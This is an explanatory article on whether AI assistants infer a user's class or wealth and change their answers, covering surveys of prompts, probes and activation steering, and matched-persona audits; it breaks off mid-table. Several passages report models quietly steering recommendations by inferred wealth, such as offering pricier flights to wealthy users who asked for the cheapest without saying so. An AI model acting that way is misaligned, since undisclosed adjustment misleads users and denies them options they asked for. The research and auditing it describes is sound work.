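# Do AI assistants infer a user's class or wealth and change their answers?

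## What it means for an assistant to guess a user's class

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text in response to the text the product gives them. That text often contains signs of the user's wealth or schooling. A model can pick up those signs and answer a user who seems richer differently from one who seems poorer. Researchers have been trying to establish when this happens, how large the differences are, and whether the assistant mentions them.

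Two invented users, Robin and Jo, ask an assistant for help choosing a laptop. Robin writes, "Hello, please can you help me find a laptop for my college work? Mine broke on the bus. Thank you." Jo writes, "Recommend a laptop for college work. Mine broke on the flight back from Zurich." Both need a laptop for the same purpose, and neither gives a budget. The differences in their wording match patterns reported in *The AI Gap*, for which Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) collected 6,482 real prompts from people in the US and UK. People who placed themselves low on the social scale used more greetings and thanks, while those who placed themselves high talked more about travel.

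Suppose the assistant recommends a refurbished $300 laptop to Robin and a new $1,500 one to Jo. The model has formed an estimate of each user, which is inference, and the estimate has changed the recommendation, which is adjustment. Disclosure would mean telling the user about the assumption. The answer to Robin might include the line "I've assumed you want to keep the cost down", or it might present the $300 laptop as the right one without mentioning the assumption.

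An assistant can take one of these steps without taking the next. It could guess that Jo is the richer of the two and still recommend the same laptop to both. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models access to the profiles and inboxes of fictional users and had them recommend flights, health insurance and PhD programmes from fixed lists. For the same request, the flights GPT-5 recommended to wealthy users cost $107 more on average than those it recommended to poor users. Two small models showed almost no gap on flights, for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30.2% of trials, so it often had no financial information to use. GPT-5-nano retrieved the information but barely used it for flights, which is close to the laptop example. On insurance its gap was $56 a month, less than half that of any of the larger models with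 usable insurance results.

When the models in that experiment adjusted their answers, they usually didn't disclose it. Even when a wealthy user had asked for the cheapest flight, they seldom mentioned that a cheaper one existed or that the user's apparent wealth had affected the answer.

The usual name for inference followed by adjustment is implicit personalisation: changing an answer because of something the model has inferred about the user, and not because of something the user asked it to consider. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, illustrate it with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, so the model answers "brown"; with "colour" in the question, black and white would be the better reply. They also give a formal definition. Let *B* be the user's background and *Y* the answer. Implicit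 personalisation occurs if, for some pair of backgrounds *b*₀ and *b*₁,

P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*₀)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*₁)),

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the background and leaves the meaning of the question alone. The comparison is between whole distributions of answers because a model can reply differently to the same prompt on two occasions, and a single pair of replies proves little.

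Jin and colleagues could not set *B* directly inside a model, so they rewrote each question in another style and compared the answers. But Robin's chatty message may draw a chatty reply because the model matches the style of the message, without estimating Robin's means. Matched-persona audits, which send the same request from users who differ in a single cue, have the same problem whenever the cue is the wording itself. Equal answers also don't show that the model made no inference. As Jin and colleagues point out, a model may identify a user's background without using it, and a differently built prompt could then cause it to use that estimate.

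### What "class" refers to

Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's position by income, wealth, education and occupation. Income is what a person receives each month and wealth is what they own minus their debts, so someone can have a lot of one and little of the other. "Class" refers to the same position when its social meaning matters, such as accent, taste and the social settings where a person feels at home. Bassignana and colleagues hold that the measurable components influence SES but often don't determine it, so they asked people to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder. They counted rungs 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle class and 8 to 10 as upper class.

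Class is harder to define than age, which follows from a birth date, or gender, which most people can state in a word. Antonoplis (2022), in *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, reviewed 152 psychology articles on the effects of socioeconomic status (SES) and found that 79.6% never defined it and that together they used 147 different procedures to measure it. The choice of procedure can reverse a result. In the 2016 US presidential election, Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump and Americans with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton, so "high SES" predicts either vote, depending on whether a researcher measures income or education. Antonoplis concludes that SES cannot be measured as a single property of a person and that researchers should study the separate conditions instead.

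Income, education and occupation are correlated, but only loosely. *A systematic review on the relationship between socioeconomic conditions and emotional disorder* (Chan, Marzuki and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations among them that are generally below 0.5, and cites the example of a plumber who earns more than an adjunct professor. People's perceived position can also differ from their actual one. In a survey of 1,605 Hong Kong households cited in the review, 29% were below the poverty line, but more than half considered themselves poor.

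For an AI assistant this is a practical problem. The adjunct professor may well write like Jo but have Robin's bank balance. A model that infers education from vocabulary, and spending power from education, will recommend the $1,500 laptop to someone who cannot afford it. Experiments mostly avoid this problem by using fictional users whose class is unambiguous. Priyanshu and colleagues contrast people of high net worth with people in financial trouble, and acknowledge that such a sharp split may exaggerate the signal a realistic range of incomes would produce.

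Signals of class also don't carry over well between countries. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) used Chilean surnames that local research had tied to high or low status. The same surnames may mean little elsewhere, even in other Spanish-speaking countries. Findings about surnames in Santiago and investment emails in Denver can both be described as findings about class while measuring rather different things.

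### Where a model gets its information

A cue is any feature of a message, history or profile from which a model could infer who the user is. Robin's bus and Jo's flight are cues, as are a name, a dialect, a job title and a question about food banks. Many cues work as proxies, standing in for class because they correlate with it. The standard example is a postcode, which predicts income.

The most obvious source of clues to a user's class is the current message, but the model can also read earlier turns in the conversation. Jo may have asked about ski resorts twenty minutes before asking about laptops. A conversation's topic can act as a proxy for class, but Abeliuk and colleagues summarise *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) as finding that models struggle to infer users' social characteristics from implicit cues in realistic conversation histories.

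An assistant's memory consists of facts about a user that the product stores and gives to the model in later conversations, perhaps months afterwards. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, describe three forms of memory in ChatGPT: saved memories, insights that the product draws from past chats, and custom instructions that users write themselves. They also found that users have little control over what gets saved. When they repeated a set of political statements up to ten times, ChatGPT stored nothing. When they discussed abortion with it, it saved a paragraph on the user's views after eight messages, and then saved the bare sentence "I support DEI programs" at the first attempt. In new chats on other subjects, the answers leaned towards the politics that the stored statements implied. The study covered one version of ChatGPT and did not look at class,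 but a remark about a missed rent payment could be stored and affect later answers in the same way.

Connected accounts give an assistant many more clues to a user's class. Someone who links a mailbox so that an assistant can sort it also gives it access to pension statements, overdraft warnings and receipts. When Priyanshu and colleagues let the models see only the subject lines of emails, none of the thirteen recommended significantly more expensive flights to wealthy users. Gaps in price appeared once the models could read the messages.

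Finally, the company that runs the product can insert its own data, such as an account profile, a location or the type of device. Users do not normally see this data. The device alone might suggest a user's class, since Bassignana and colleagues found that daily smartphone use is much the same in every class, while daily use of laptops, tablets and smartwatches is higher in the middle and upper classes.

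### Stated and inferred, need and type

Low income is a stated attribute if Robin writes "I'm on a low income", and an inferred one if the model concludes it from a mention of the bus. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, makes the same distinction. The researchers told the model to use the facts that participants had supplied and not to speculate further about them. They call adjusting to the model's own conclusions "second-order personalising" and leave it for future work.

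Because of safety training, stating an attribute may not affect an answer more than hinting at it does, even though a statement leaves less to guess. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that commercial models refuse to reason openly from a demographic label, as when a user asks what career she can have "as a woman", yet act on demographics they have inferred from context. A refusal to discuss someone's class is therefore poor evidence that class has no influence on the answer.

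Tailoring an answer to a need is also different from tailoring it to a supposed type of person. "Under $400" is a need, and a millionaire who types it should get the same list as Robin. "People who take the bus buy cheap laptops" is an assumption about a type of person, and Robin may have saved for two years for a good machine. Models treat the two differently. In the flight experiment by Priyanshu and colleagues, a numerical price cap brought the gap between rich and poor users close to zero in most of the capable models. The word "cheapest" did not do so reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given that instruction, still recommended flights that cost wealthy users $208 more. The researchers suspect that the model takes "cheapest" to mean cheap for that type of user.

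Some cues signal a user's status and also bear on what answer would be useful. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions being a vice-president of strategy at a consulting firm. The job signals status, but it is also a fair reason to pitch a business answer at a higher level. Whether tailoring answers to a user's type can itself serve the user is a separate moral dispute.

### What can differ in the answer

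Researchers have looked for the effect of class on several features of an assistant's answers. They check whether the facts are right and how much of the relevant material the user gets. They also check for refusals and caution, such as declining a medical question or telling the user to see a doctor. They compare the amounts of money the assistant advises, such as the salary to ask for or the sum to invest, and the prices of the products it recommends. They measure tone by counting hedges ("perhaps", "might") and boosters ("certainly"), or by scoring how positive the language is.

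Some of these outcomes are more worrying than others. A wrong fact is bad for anyone, but a cheaper laptop may be just what Robin wanted. Differences in tone are the hardest to interpret, because their direction varies between models. When Abeliuk and colleagues put the same career questions to three models under high-status and low-status Chilean names, GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to the high-status names and Qwen-2.5 to the low-status ones. The newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone.

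### Why a model would do this without instructions

Developers first train a language model to predict how passages of human text continue. Knowing who wrote a passage helps predict what comes next, so the training favours models that pick up clues about the author. *Beyond Memorization* tested this ability on real Reddit profiles and found that models could infer attributes such as income, location and sex, with up to 85% accuracy on the first guess. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found that several open-weight chatbots have a "User Model", a set of directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to inferences about the user. Researchers detect these directions with simple classifiers called probes.

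Adjustment plausibly has the same origin as inference, because human text also records how people treat one another. Salespeople show more expensive products to well-dressed customers, and advice columns use a different tone for struggling readers than for comfortable ones. A model that learns to continue such text also learns those habits. Developers then train it further on human judgements of which answers are better, and if the judges prefer answers that seem to suit the asker, this stage would strengthen the habits.

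Nobody has yet shown how much each stage contributes, and Abeliuk and colleagues list this as an open problem. Priyanshu and colleagues gave their models a neutral system prompt with no instruction to consider wealth. GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, which come from three different companies, still raised and lowered their recommendations for largely the same fictional users, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95. The human text that all three companies train on could explain this agreement, but similar methods in later training would also produce it.

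## Which signs of class appear in users' text, and how models read them

Most of what researchers know about how class shows in messages to chatbots comes from one survey. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana and colleagues recruited 1,000 native English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They asked for the last ten questions or requests each person had sent to a chatbot, and required at least five from anyone who used chatbots nearly every day. The first large round brought in mostly middle-class people, so they recruited 380 more from the bottom and top of the social ladder.

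Upper-class participants wrote shorter prompts, averaging 18.4 words, compared with 22.3 for middle-class and 27.0 for lower-class participants. They also used slightly more abstract words. On a published scale that rates English words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), upper-class prompts averaged 2.57 and lower-class prompts 2.66. Both differences are statistically significant, but the 0.09 gap in concreteness is too small to notice in a single message.

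The subjects people raised differ more clearly by class. On money, lower-class participants asked how to reduce debt and where in the US it was cheapest to live, while upper-class participants asked about the crypto market and how long to invest for. A lower-class participant wanted a cover letter for a restaurant job, and an upper-class one wanted leadership strategies for managing a team. Middle- and upper-class people more often had the chatbot write, edit, code or analyse data, while lower-class people more often brainstormed, asked general-knowledge questions or just chatted. Many subjects, including translation, medical advice and mental health, came up in every class.

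Robin's "hello" and "thank you" are weaker evidence of class than the laptop example may have suggested. Greetings and polite phrases appeared in 6.34% of prompts from lower-class users and 4.29% of those from upper-class users, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers expected the prompts to be "easily distinguishable", and trained a simple classifier on word counts to check. It scored 39.25 on macro-F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, weights the three classes equally and has a maximum of 100. Always naming the most common class would have scored 25.02. The words therefore carry some information about class, but the classes overlap a great deal. A large language model might pick up more than this classifier did. The data are also limited because paid survey-takers are not typical users and some may have had a chatbot invent their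 ten prompts.

### Style without the subject matter

Subject matter reveals a lot about a user's class, and style alone may reveal something too. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from lower-status and upper-status online communities. They found the lower-status communities through keywords such as "poverty" and "frugal", and the upper-status ones through hobbies such as golf and sailing. They measured 94 features of style, including word length, the share of pronouns and the depth of sentence structure.

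Reddit posts from the upper-status communities were slightly harder to read than those from the lower-status ones. They averaged 7.18 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which expresses a text's difficulty as a US school grade, compared with 7.04 for the lower-status posts. With more than 3,600 posts, the difference is statistically significant, but it is only about a seventh of a school year.

The study mainly tested whether models pick up such differences and reproduce them. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text and asked them to write the rest. The models followed the human pattern on a few features, such as using more pronouns and adverbs when they continued lower-status posts. They adapted little on most others, and telling them to copy the style of the opening hardly helped. When the prompt named the writer's status, the models exaggerated the differences.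 Their lower-status texts used shorter words than the real ones, and their upper-status texts used longer words. Mistral and Qwen even reversed some differences, for example by writing longer texts for upper-status writers, who actually wrote shorter ones.

In persona tests, a model may give a chatty reply to a chatty message only because it mimics the style. These models did little to match the class style of a post unless the prompt named a class, so mimicry is a less likely explanation for large differences between answers to rich and poor users. This evidence is limited because continuing someone's post is a different task from answering that person, and someone who posts about sailing may not be rich.

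### How far one cue should move an estimate

Even a good cue supports only a modest conclusion. Suppose that 30% of an assistant's users are poor, and that some cue, perhaps a question about discount shops, appears in 40% of poor users' messages and in 20% of everyone else's. Of 1,000 users, 300 are poor, and 120 of them give the cue. Of the other 700, 140 give it as well. Bayes' rule, which combines how common a group is with how often its members give the cue, yields

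P(poor | cue) = (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.26 ≈ 0.46.

Although the cue is twice as common among the poor, most users who give it are not poor. An assistant that treated them all as poor would be wrong about 140 out of 260 people.

Real cues can be weaker than this invented one. If the survey's figures on greetings are accurate and a user is equally likely to be lower or upper class, a greeting raises the probability that the user is lower class from 50% to 60%.

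Several cues together can be much stronger evidence than one. In the invented example, the odds that a user is poor start at 3 to 7, and each cue that is twice as common among the poor doubles them. One cue makes the odds 6 to 7 (a probability of 46%), two make them 12 to 7 (63%) and three make them 24 to 7 (77%). This arithmetic holds only if the cues are independent within each class. Someone worried about rent will probably mention the rent, the budget and the extra shifts in the same conversation, and a model that counts these as three separate pieces of evidence will assign far too high a probability to the user being poor.

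### Asking a model to guess

The most direct test is to give a model someone's writing and ask about the author. *Beyond Memorization*, the 2023 experiment that made models' ability to do this widely known, had nine models infer eight attributes of 520 Reddit users from 5,814 comments. GPT-4 placed one commuter in Melbourne based on their mention of a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with that city.

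The study's 85% accuracy covers all eight attributes together. Income accounts for only 53 of the 1,184 labels, so the models could have got most incomes wrong without changing the total much. The researchers labeled the profiles by reading them and did not check the users' actual earnings, so a correct answer means that the model agreed with a careful human reader.

In a later experiment, *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o link each conclusion about a user to the posts that supported it. On a benchmark of invented users, the system got 86.7% of eight attributes right, including income, slightly below two earlier methods that didn't trace their evidence. For real Reddit users, conclusions about age and sex rested on only about 3% of a typical user's posts. For the invented users, the cited posts alone were enough to recover the right attribute in 58.2% of cases, against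 4.9% for the same number of random posts. Profiles seem to depend more on a few telling remarks than on a general manner of writing, which fits the survey's finding that topics separate the classes better than style.

Unlike those experiments, which supplied long histories, *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models a single question at a time, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", and asked whether the person asking had a low or a high income. It used 212 questions chosen because they contained no explicit demographic information. GPT-4.1 Mini, Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku nearly always gave an answer, and GPT-5 nearly always declined. Almost every model that answered chose "high" far more often than "low". One explanation for answering "high" to a question about going on a cruise was that cruises imply spare cash.

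Panda and colleagues hold that declining to guess is the only correct response. That is a little too strict, because by Bayes' rule a question about cruises probably does shift the odds slightly, though not enough to justify a flat answer of "high". The main prompt also made declining difficult, since it offered two incomes and no "unknown". When the researchers added that option and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, the models guessed far less often. The very high rates therefore largely reflect how readily models choose from the options they are given. Their tilt towards "high" may be reasonable, given that the upper-class people in the survey by Bassignana and colleagues used chatbots more often than the lower-class ones.

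### Reading the estimate from inside the model

In ordinary use, nobody asks the assistant to estimate the user's class. When someone asks about laptops, the assistant answers without stating any estimate it may have made. Researchers use linear probes to look for such estimates inside the model.

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called the activation vector *h*, which it revises at every layer. In the models discussed here, *h* holds several thousand numbers. A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can recover a fact about the user from *h*.

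To build one, researchers first collect conversations in which they know the user's status. At the end of each they add an unfinished sentence, "I think the socioeconomic status of this user is", run the model and save *h* at the last word. They then fit a weight for every number in *h*, which gives a second vector, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)),

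comes out close to 1 for high-status users and close to 0 for the rest. The product *w*·*h* multiplies each number in *h* by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns that total into a probability: a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88, and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. With more than two classes, researchers can fit one set of weights for each class and take the highest result. Finally they test the probe on conversations that they kept out of the fitting.

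An accurate probe shows that the information is present in *h*. It doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes an answer, and for that researchers turn to activation steering. While the model is working on its answer, they replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *αw*,

where *α* is a number they choose. The probe's total then becomes *w*·*h* + *b* + *α*(*w*·*w*). Because *w*·*w* is always positive, a positive *α* raises the estimated status and a negative *α* lowers it, while the user's text stays exactly the same. If the answer changes, the direction *w* has an influence on answers.

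### The Harvard dashboard

The best-known use of these methods on class comes from Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg's group at Harvard. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, recounts how Viégas, a computer scientist, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress. She and Wattenberg wondered what else a chatbot might be assuming about its users, and their group set out to measure those assumptions.

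Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status (SES) on an open model from Meta's Llama family. They had no real conversations from users of known status, so they used conversations written by language models, including 3,000 for SES. The SES probe reached an accuracy of 0.97, and steering had a success rate of 0.97 on 30 questions. In one case, the model stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii when steered towards low status. The user had not mentioned money, and nothing in the answer showed that options had been left out.

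The group then built a dashboard that showed the model's running estimates beside the chat and let users change them, and tested it with 19 people. When one participant set the status to low, the model proposed a shorter trip to the Maldives. Seven participants said that the dashboard made the system more transparent. Others were uneasy at seeing themselves analysed, though one of them still preferred a visible, adjustable estimate to a hidden one.

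It is unclear whether the probe's accuracy of 0.97 would hold for real users, because Chen and colleagues never compared its SES estimates with real users' actual status. The probe learned from conversations that a language model had written while playing, say, a lower-class user, and the Reddit experiment suggests that models tend to exaggerate a class when they know they are imitating it. A probe trained on such text may be excellent at recognising exaggerated signs of class but worse at recognising real ones. Weaver reports that participants at a 2025 workshop on the dashboard raised the same concern. Some thought that the probes reflected stereotypes more than insight, and the workshop produced a proposal to use real conversations in future studies.

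Steering has a different limit. Researchers choose *α*, and they may push *h* much further than any real message would. The flights to Hawaii show that the model's estimate of class can affect its recommendations, but not how much Robin's mention of the bus would affect them through that estimate.

### Changing one feature at a time

An experiment published in August 2026 measured how much ordinary wording changes the estimate of a user's class. The researcher edited 48 neutral messages on everyday subjects such as travel, cooking and tech support to make 520 minimal pairs, which are two versions of a message that differ in a single feature. Some edits added an emoji, slang or a word about price. Others changed the grammar or spelling, or had the user disclose something directly. The researcher then ran both versions through Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and compared the outputs of probes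 modelled on those from Harvard.

The SES estimate responded most to direct disclosure, words about price, and slang. Adding a word such as "cheapest" or "five-star" changed the predicted class in 27% of pairs. Adding an emoji changed it in 25%, and the emoji kept most of its effect even in the middle of a message. Some changes, such as writing "I am" instead of "I'm" or switching from American to British spelling, had almost no effect on any attribute. Complex grammar mainly raised the estimate of education.

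Luxury words changed the predicted class in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget words did so in only 1 of 16. The researcher suggests that the training data may be responsible. A more specific possible explanation, based on Bayes' rule, is that people of every class ask for the cheapest flight but few poor people ask for a five-star hotel, so "five-star" is much better evidence of class. The model's starting estimate may also matter, since one that is already low cannot drop to a lower class. The experiment's 26 pairs are too few to separate these explanations.

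The researcher repeated the test on three larger models, from 7 to 9 billion parameters, with new probes for each. The edits affected the attributes in much the same pattern, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, so the associations are evidently not specific to one small model. They could still be produced by the probes, which all derive from the same method. The gender probe gives some reason for caution, because it rated a neutral question 94% likely to come from a man and a message containing "My husband and I" 97% likely to come from one.

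Only one demonstration in this experiment examined whether the model's estimate of the user affected its answer, and it concerned gender. Adding an emoji to a question about turbulence on a long flight changed the gender estimate from male to female, and the reply focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the researcher steered the estimate back to male but kept the emoji, that emphasis disappeared. The experiment didn't include an equivalent test for class. The experiments on salary and saving advice address that question with frontier models.

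### Stereotyped topics against stated income

The pairs above were single messages, but real users often talk for several turns before asking for a recommendation. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) scripted such multi-turn conversations for three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated user began either by stating their income background ("I'm from a low income family") or with a plain greeting. Six turns followed about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The researchers drew most of the topics from social-science articles on what people associate with each group. They took the traits from an existing bias test. In one low-status example, the user says that friends joke about "me being lazy".

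Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided part of the problem with the Harvard probes by training theirs on the bare introductions, so the probes learned from statements of income rather than from a model's portrayal of how poor people talk. They also gave the probes a "no information" option. As a second measure, they checked which status the model gave a higher probability as the ending of the sentence "I think the socioeconomic status of this user is".

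When the user had not stated an income, the three models behaved differently. Gemma's probe indicated high status in 19.3% of cases after neutral conversations and 66.1% after conversations full of high-status topics. Low-status topics had a smaller effect, raising the share of "low" readings from 77.0% to 85.8%, because Gemma already leaned towards "low". *DAIQ* found the opposite tilt, so models don't all make the same default assumption about their users. Llama's and OLMo's probes did not respond to the topics. On the second measure, however, OLMo rated "low" as the more probable ending in 76.8% of conversations after low-status topics, up from 31.2%. A null result from a probe is therefore weak evidence that the topics had no effect on the model.

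The probe's reading was more stable when users stated their income, but it did not always match what they had said. The table shows how often it matched after six turns on neutral topics and after six turns on topics that people associate with the opposite status.

| Model | Stated income | Neutral topics | Topics of the opposite status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | High | 100% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Low | 99.6% | 90.3% |
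| Llama 3.1 8B | High | 98.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Low | 100% | 94.0% |

In both models, low-status topics overrode a stated high income more often than high-status topics overrode a stated low one. Llama's result is odd because the same low-status topics hadn't changed its probe's reading when the user stated no income. Every turn in these conversations also contains a stereotype, which is rare in real ones, and models infer much less from realistic conversation histories.

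Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct the model's estimates by steering. Steering towards the status a user had stated worked well. For users who had stated nothing, they steered towards "no information", but across the study's four attributes this mostly made the answers mention the stereotyped group more often. Stronger steering eventually reduced the text to repetitions of the group's name.

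Little of this appeared in the models' answers. When users who had not stated an income asked directly, "What is my socio-economic status?", the models named the stereotyped status in at most 2.4% of conversations. They almost never named it in reply to practical questions such as "What's the best phone for me?" either. But the researchers counted answers with a keyword search that caught only explicit mentions of a status, and a recommendation can reflect someone's income without naming it. When they read a sample of answers, they noticed that Llama in particular offered "high-end options" to some users who had stated their incomes at the start and "budget-friendly" or "affordable" ones to others who had also done so. The keyword search could not detect whether models treated users the same way when they had only inferred their incomes.

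## How audits with matched users work and what they can show

Matched-persona audits can catch differences that a keyword search misses, because they compare the answers different users get to the same request. Social scientists ran tests of this kind on people for decades before anyone ran them on language models, and had already run into some of the same problems.

### Tests on listeners and employers

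In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues studied how people in Canada judged speakers of French and English. Soukup quotes their procedure in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*. Four bilingual men each recorded the same passage of philosophical prose in both languages. Listeners rated the eight recordings without being told they would hear some men twice. Because the speaker and the text stayed the same, any difference between a man's French and English ratings pointed to the language. Linguists call this the matched-guise technique.

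Later studies also hid from listeners that the same person spoke in both recordings, but Soukup doubts that this is necessary. In a trial run in Oman, a man recognised his own aunt in both recordings and still rated her as much less educated when she spoke Baluchi, a minority language, than when she spoke Arabic. Concealment is hardly an issue with a language model, because researchers can put each request in a new conversation.

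Bertrand and Mullainathan applied the idea to hiring in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent 4,870 invented résumés, each randomly given a distinctively White or African-American name, to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. A White name raised callbacks about as much as eight extra years of experience. The researchers also assigned addresses at random, and résumés with addresses in wealthier neighbourhoods received more callbacks.

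The names might have signalled class as well as race. To check, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up the share of mothers choosing each name who had finished high school. If employers were reacting to class, names from better-educated families should have had higher callback rates. Within each combination of race and sex, their rates were slightly lower, though the pattern was not statistically significant. For example, 77.2% of mothers who named a daughter Aisha had finished high school, compared with 31.3% for Latonya, but the callback rate was 2.2% for Aisha and 9.1% for Latonya.

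That check relies on birth records, but employers respond to what they believe about a name. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people in the US about 1,000 names. Respondents expected people with typically Black or Hispanic names to have less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. They still placed Black names lower than White ones when they knew the person's degree, although an Ivy League degree made the difference much smaller. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was more common among children of highly educated Black mothers, as Jalen and Nia are. An audit that varies names to study race may therefore be measuring class too, and its result may depend on which names the researchers picked.

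Some audits of human decision-makers have deliberately varied class. In *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, Rivera and Tilcsik (2016) audited 316 offices of large law firms in 14 US cities and found that signs of a privileged background helped male applicants but not female applicants. In a follow-up experiment and interviews, lawyers saw upper-class candidates of both sexes as a better fit for the firm but suspected the women of being less committed to a full-time career.

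### The quantity an audit estimates

Let *C* be the cue, with the two values *a* and *b*, let *q* be the request, and let *Y* be a number that researchers take from the answer, such as a price. The effect of the cue on that request is

τ(*q*) = E[*Y* | do(*C* = *a*), *q*] − E[*Y* | do(*C* = *b*), *q*],

where E stands for the mean over all the answers the model might give and "do" again marks what the experimenter sets. The average of τ(*q*) over many requests is the audit's estimand, the quantity that it tries to estimate. If *a* is a wealthy user, *b* a poor one and *Y* the recommended price, the estimand is the price gap. An assistant that recommends laptops costing $740 on average to users who mention a flight, and $640 to otherwise identical users who mention a bus, has a price gap of $100.

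Researchers can send a model two versions of the same request that differ only in cues about the user's class or wealth, then compare the answers directly. This makes audits of models cheaper and more precise than audits of people. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same résumé under two names, so they had to assign names at random and contact many employers.

An average can still hide effects that cancel out. If an assistant recommends laptops that are $100 cheaper to poor users and phones that are $100 more expensive, the average price difference across both products is zero, even though class affected every answer. Jin and colleagues' definition of implicit personalisation avoids this problem because it compares whole distributions of answers for particular users. An audit that reports only one average difference tests a weaker condition than that definition.

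### Counterfactual fairness

Many audits take their idea of equal treatment from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. On their definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, a prediction *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if

P(*Ŷ*(*A* ← *a*, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*A* ← *a*′, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

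for every possible outcome *y* and every other group *a*′. Here *A* is the protected attribute, such as race, *X* is everything else the system observes about the person, and *U* stands for background factors that nobody observes directly. The arrow means setting *A* to a value and letting everything that *A* influences change with it.

To apply the definition, an analyst estimates *U* from what is known about the person. The analyst then changes *A* in a causal model, which is a set of equations for what influences what, and calculates what the system would have predicted. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If people of one race also tend to prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, the insurer overcharges them even though it never looks at race. Similarly, an assistant whose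 prompt leaves out income could still react to things that go with income.

A matched-persona audit is a narrower test. It changes the cue and keeps the rest of the message the same, but a Jo who had grown up poor might have written a different message or never asked about laptops. Testing the full definition would take a causal model of how wealth affects what people ask and how they phrase it.

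The strict definition also fits wealth badly. Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is fair if it uses only factors that the protected attribute does not influence. Wealth influences budgets, so a strictly fair assistant would generally have to ignore the words "under $400". The paper also mentions variants that permit influence along chosen paths. One that let wealth affect the answer through a stated budget, but not through a remark about the bus, would suit a shopping assistant better.

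*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) describes a test closer to what chatbot auditors do. The test swaps the identity words in a text and requires a classifier to give the same result. But some swaps change the correct result. For example, a comment is more likely to be toxic if "black power" is changed to "white power". Many swaps that signal class have the same problem. If a user asks for dinner ideas and mentions shopping at a food bank, replacing "food bank" with "delicatessen" changes which ingredients the user can get.

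### Choosing the cue and the measures

Researchers who audit chatbots have used different cues and outcomes, so their results are hard to compare. Abeliuk and colleagues propose a common framework, Situated Interaction Auditing, for first-person audits, which test how a model treats the person it is talking to. Asking a model to rank résumés is a third-person audit, since the applicants are not its users. A model could rank applicants fairly and still give weaker career advice to users it thinks have low status.

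The framework sorts cues by how openly they convey who the user is. With names and surface markers, such as a surname or a neighbourhood, the model has to infer this. These cues usually suggest several traits at once, as the name María Quispe suggests both ethnicity and status in Chile, so an effect can't be attributed to one trait alone. Writing style covers dialect, formality and grammar. Stated identity means users describe themselves outright, as Robin would by writing "I'm on a low income". An assistant's memory can hold all three kinds of cue, since it can include the user's name, the style of past messages and the facts the user has disclosed.

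Abeliuk and colleagues expect explicit statements to have stronger and more consistent effects because they leave less to guess. But safety training may weaken those effects, so only an experiment that includes several kinds of cue can show which has more influence.

An audit with matched users should use the same request, word for word, for each user. When the cue is writing style, the wording has to change, but both versions must still ask for the same thing. The cues should be ones that real users produce, because a persona who mentions a yacht in every message may get a reaction that ordinary wealthy users never would.

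Audits should also combine cues. In a crossed design, researchers test every combination of, for example, class and gender, then subtract the effect of class for women from its effect for men. In Rivera and Tilcsik's study of law firms, only men benefited from signs of higher class, which an average over both sexes would have hidden. Under the framework, audits should also use conversations that resemble real use, preferably over several turns, and measure the answers in more than one way. The framework sorts these measures into five groups.

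| Group | What researchers measure | A difference in the laptop example |
|---|---|---|
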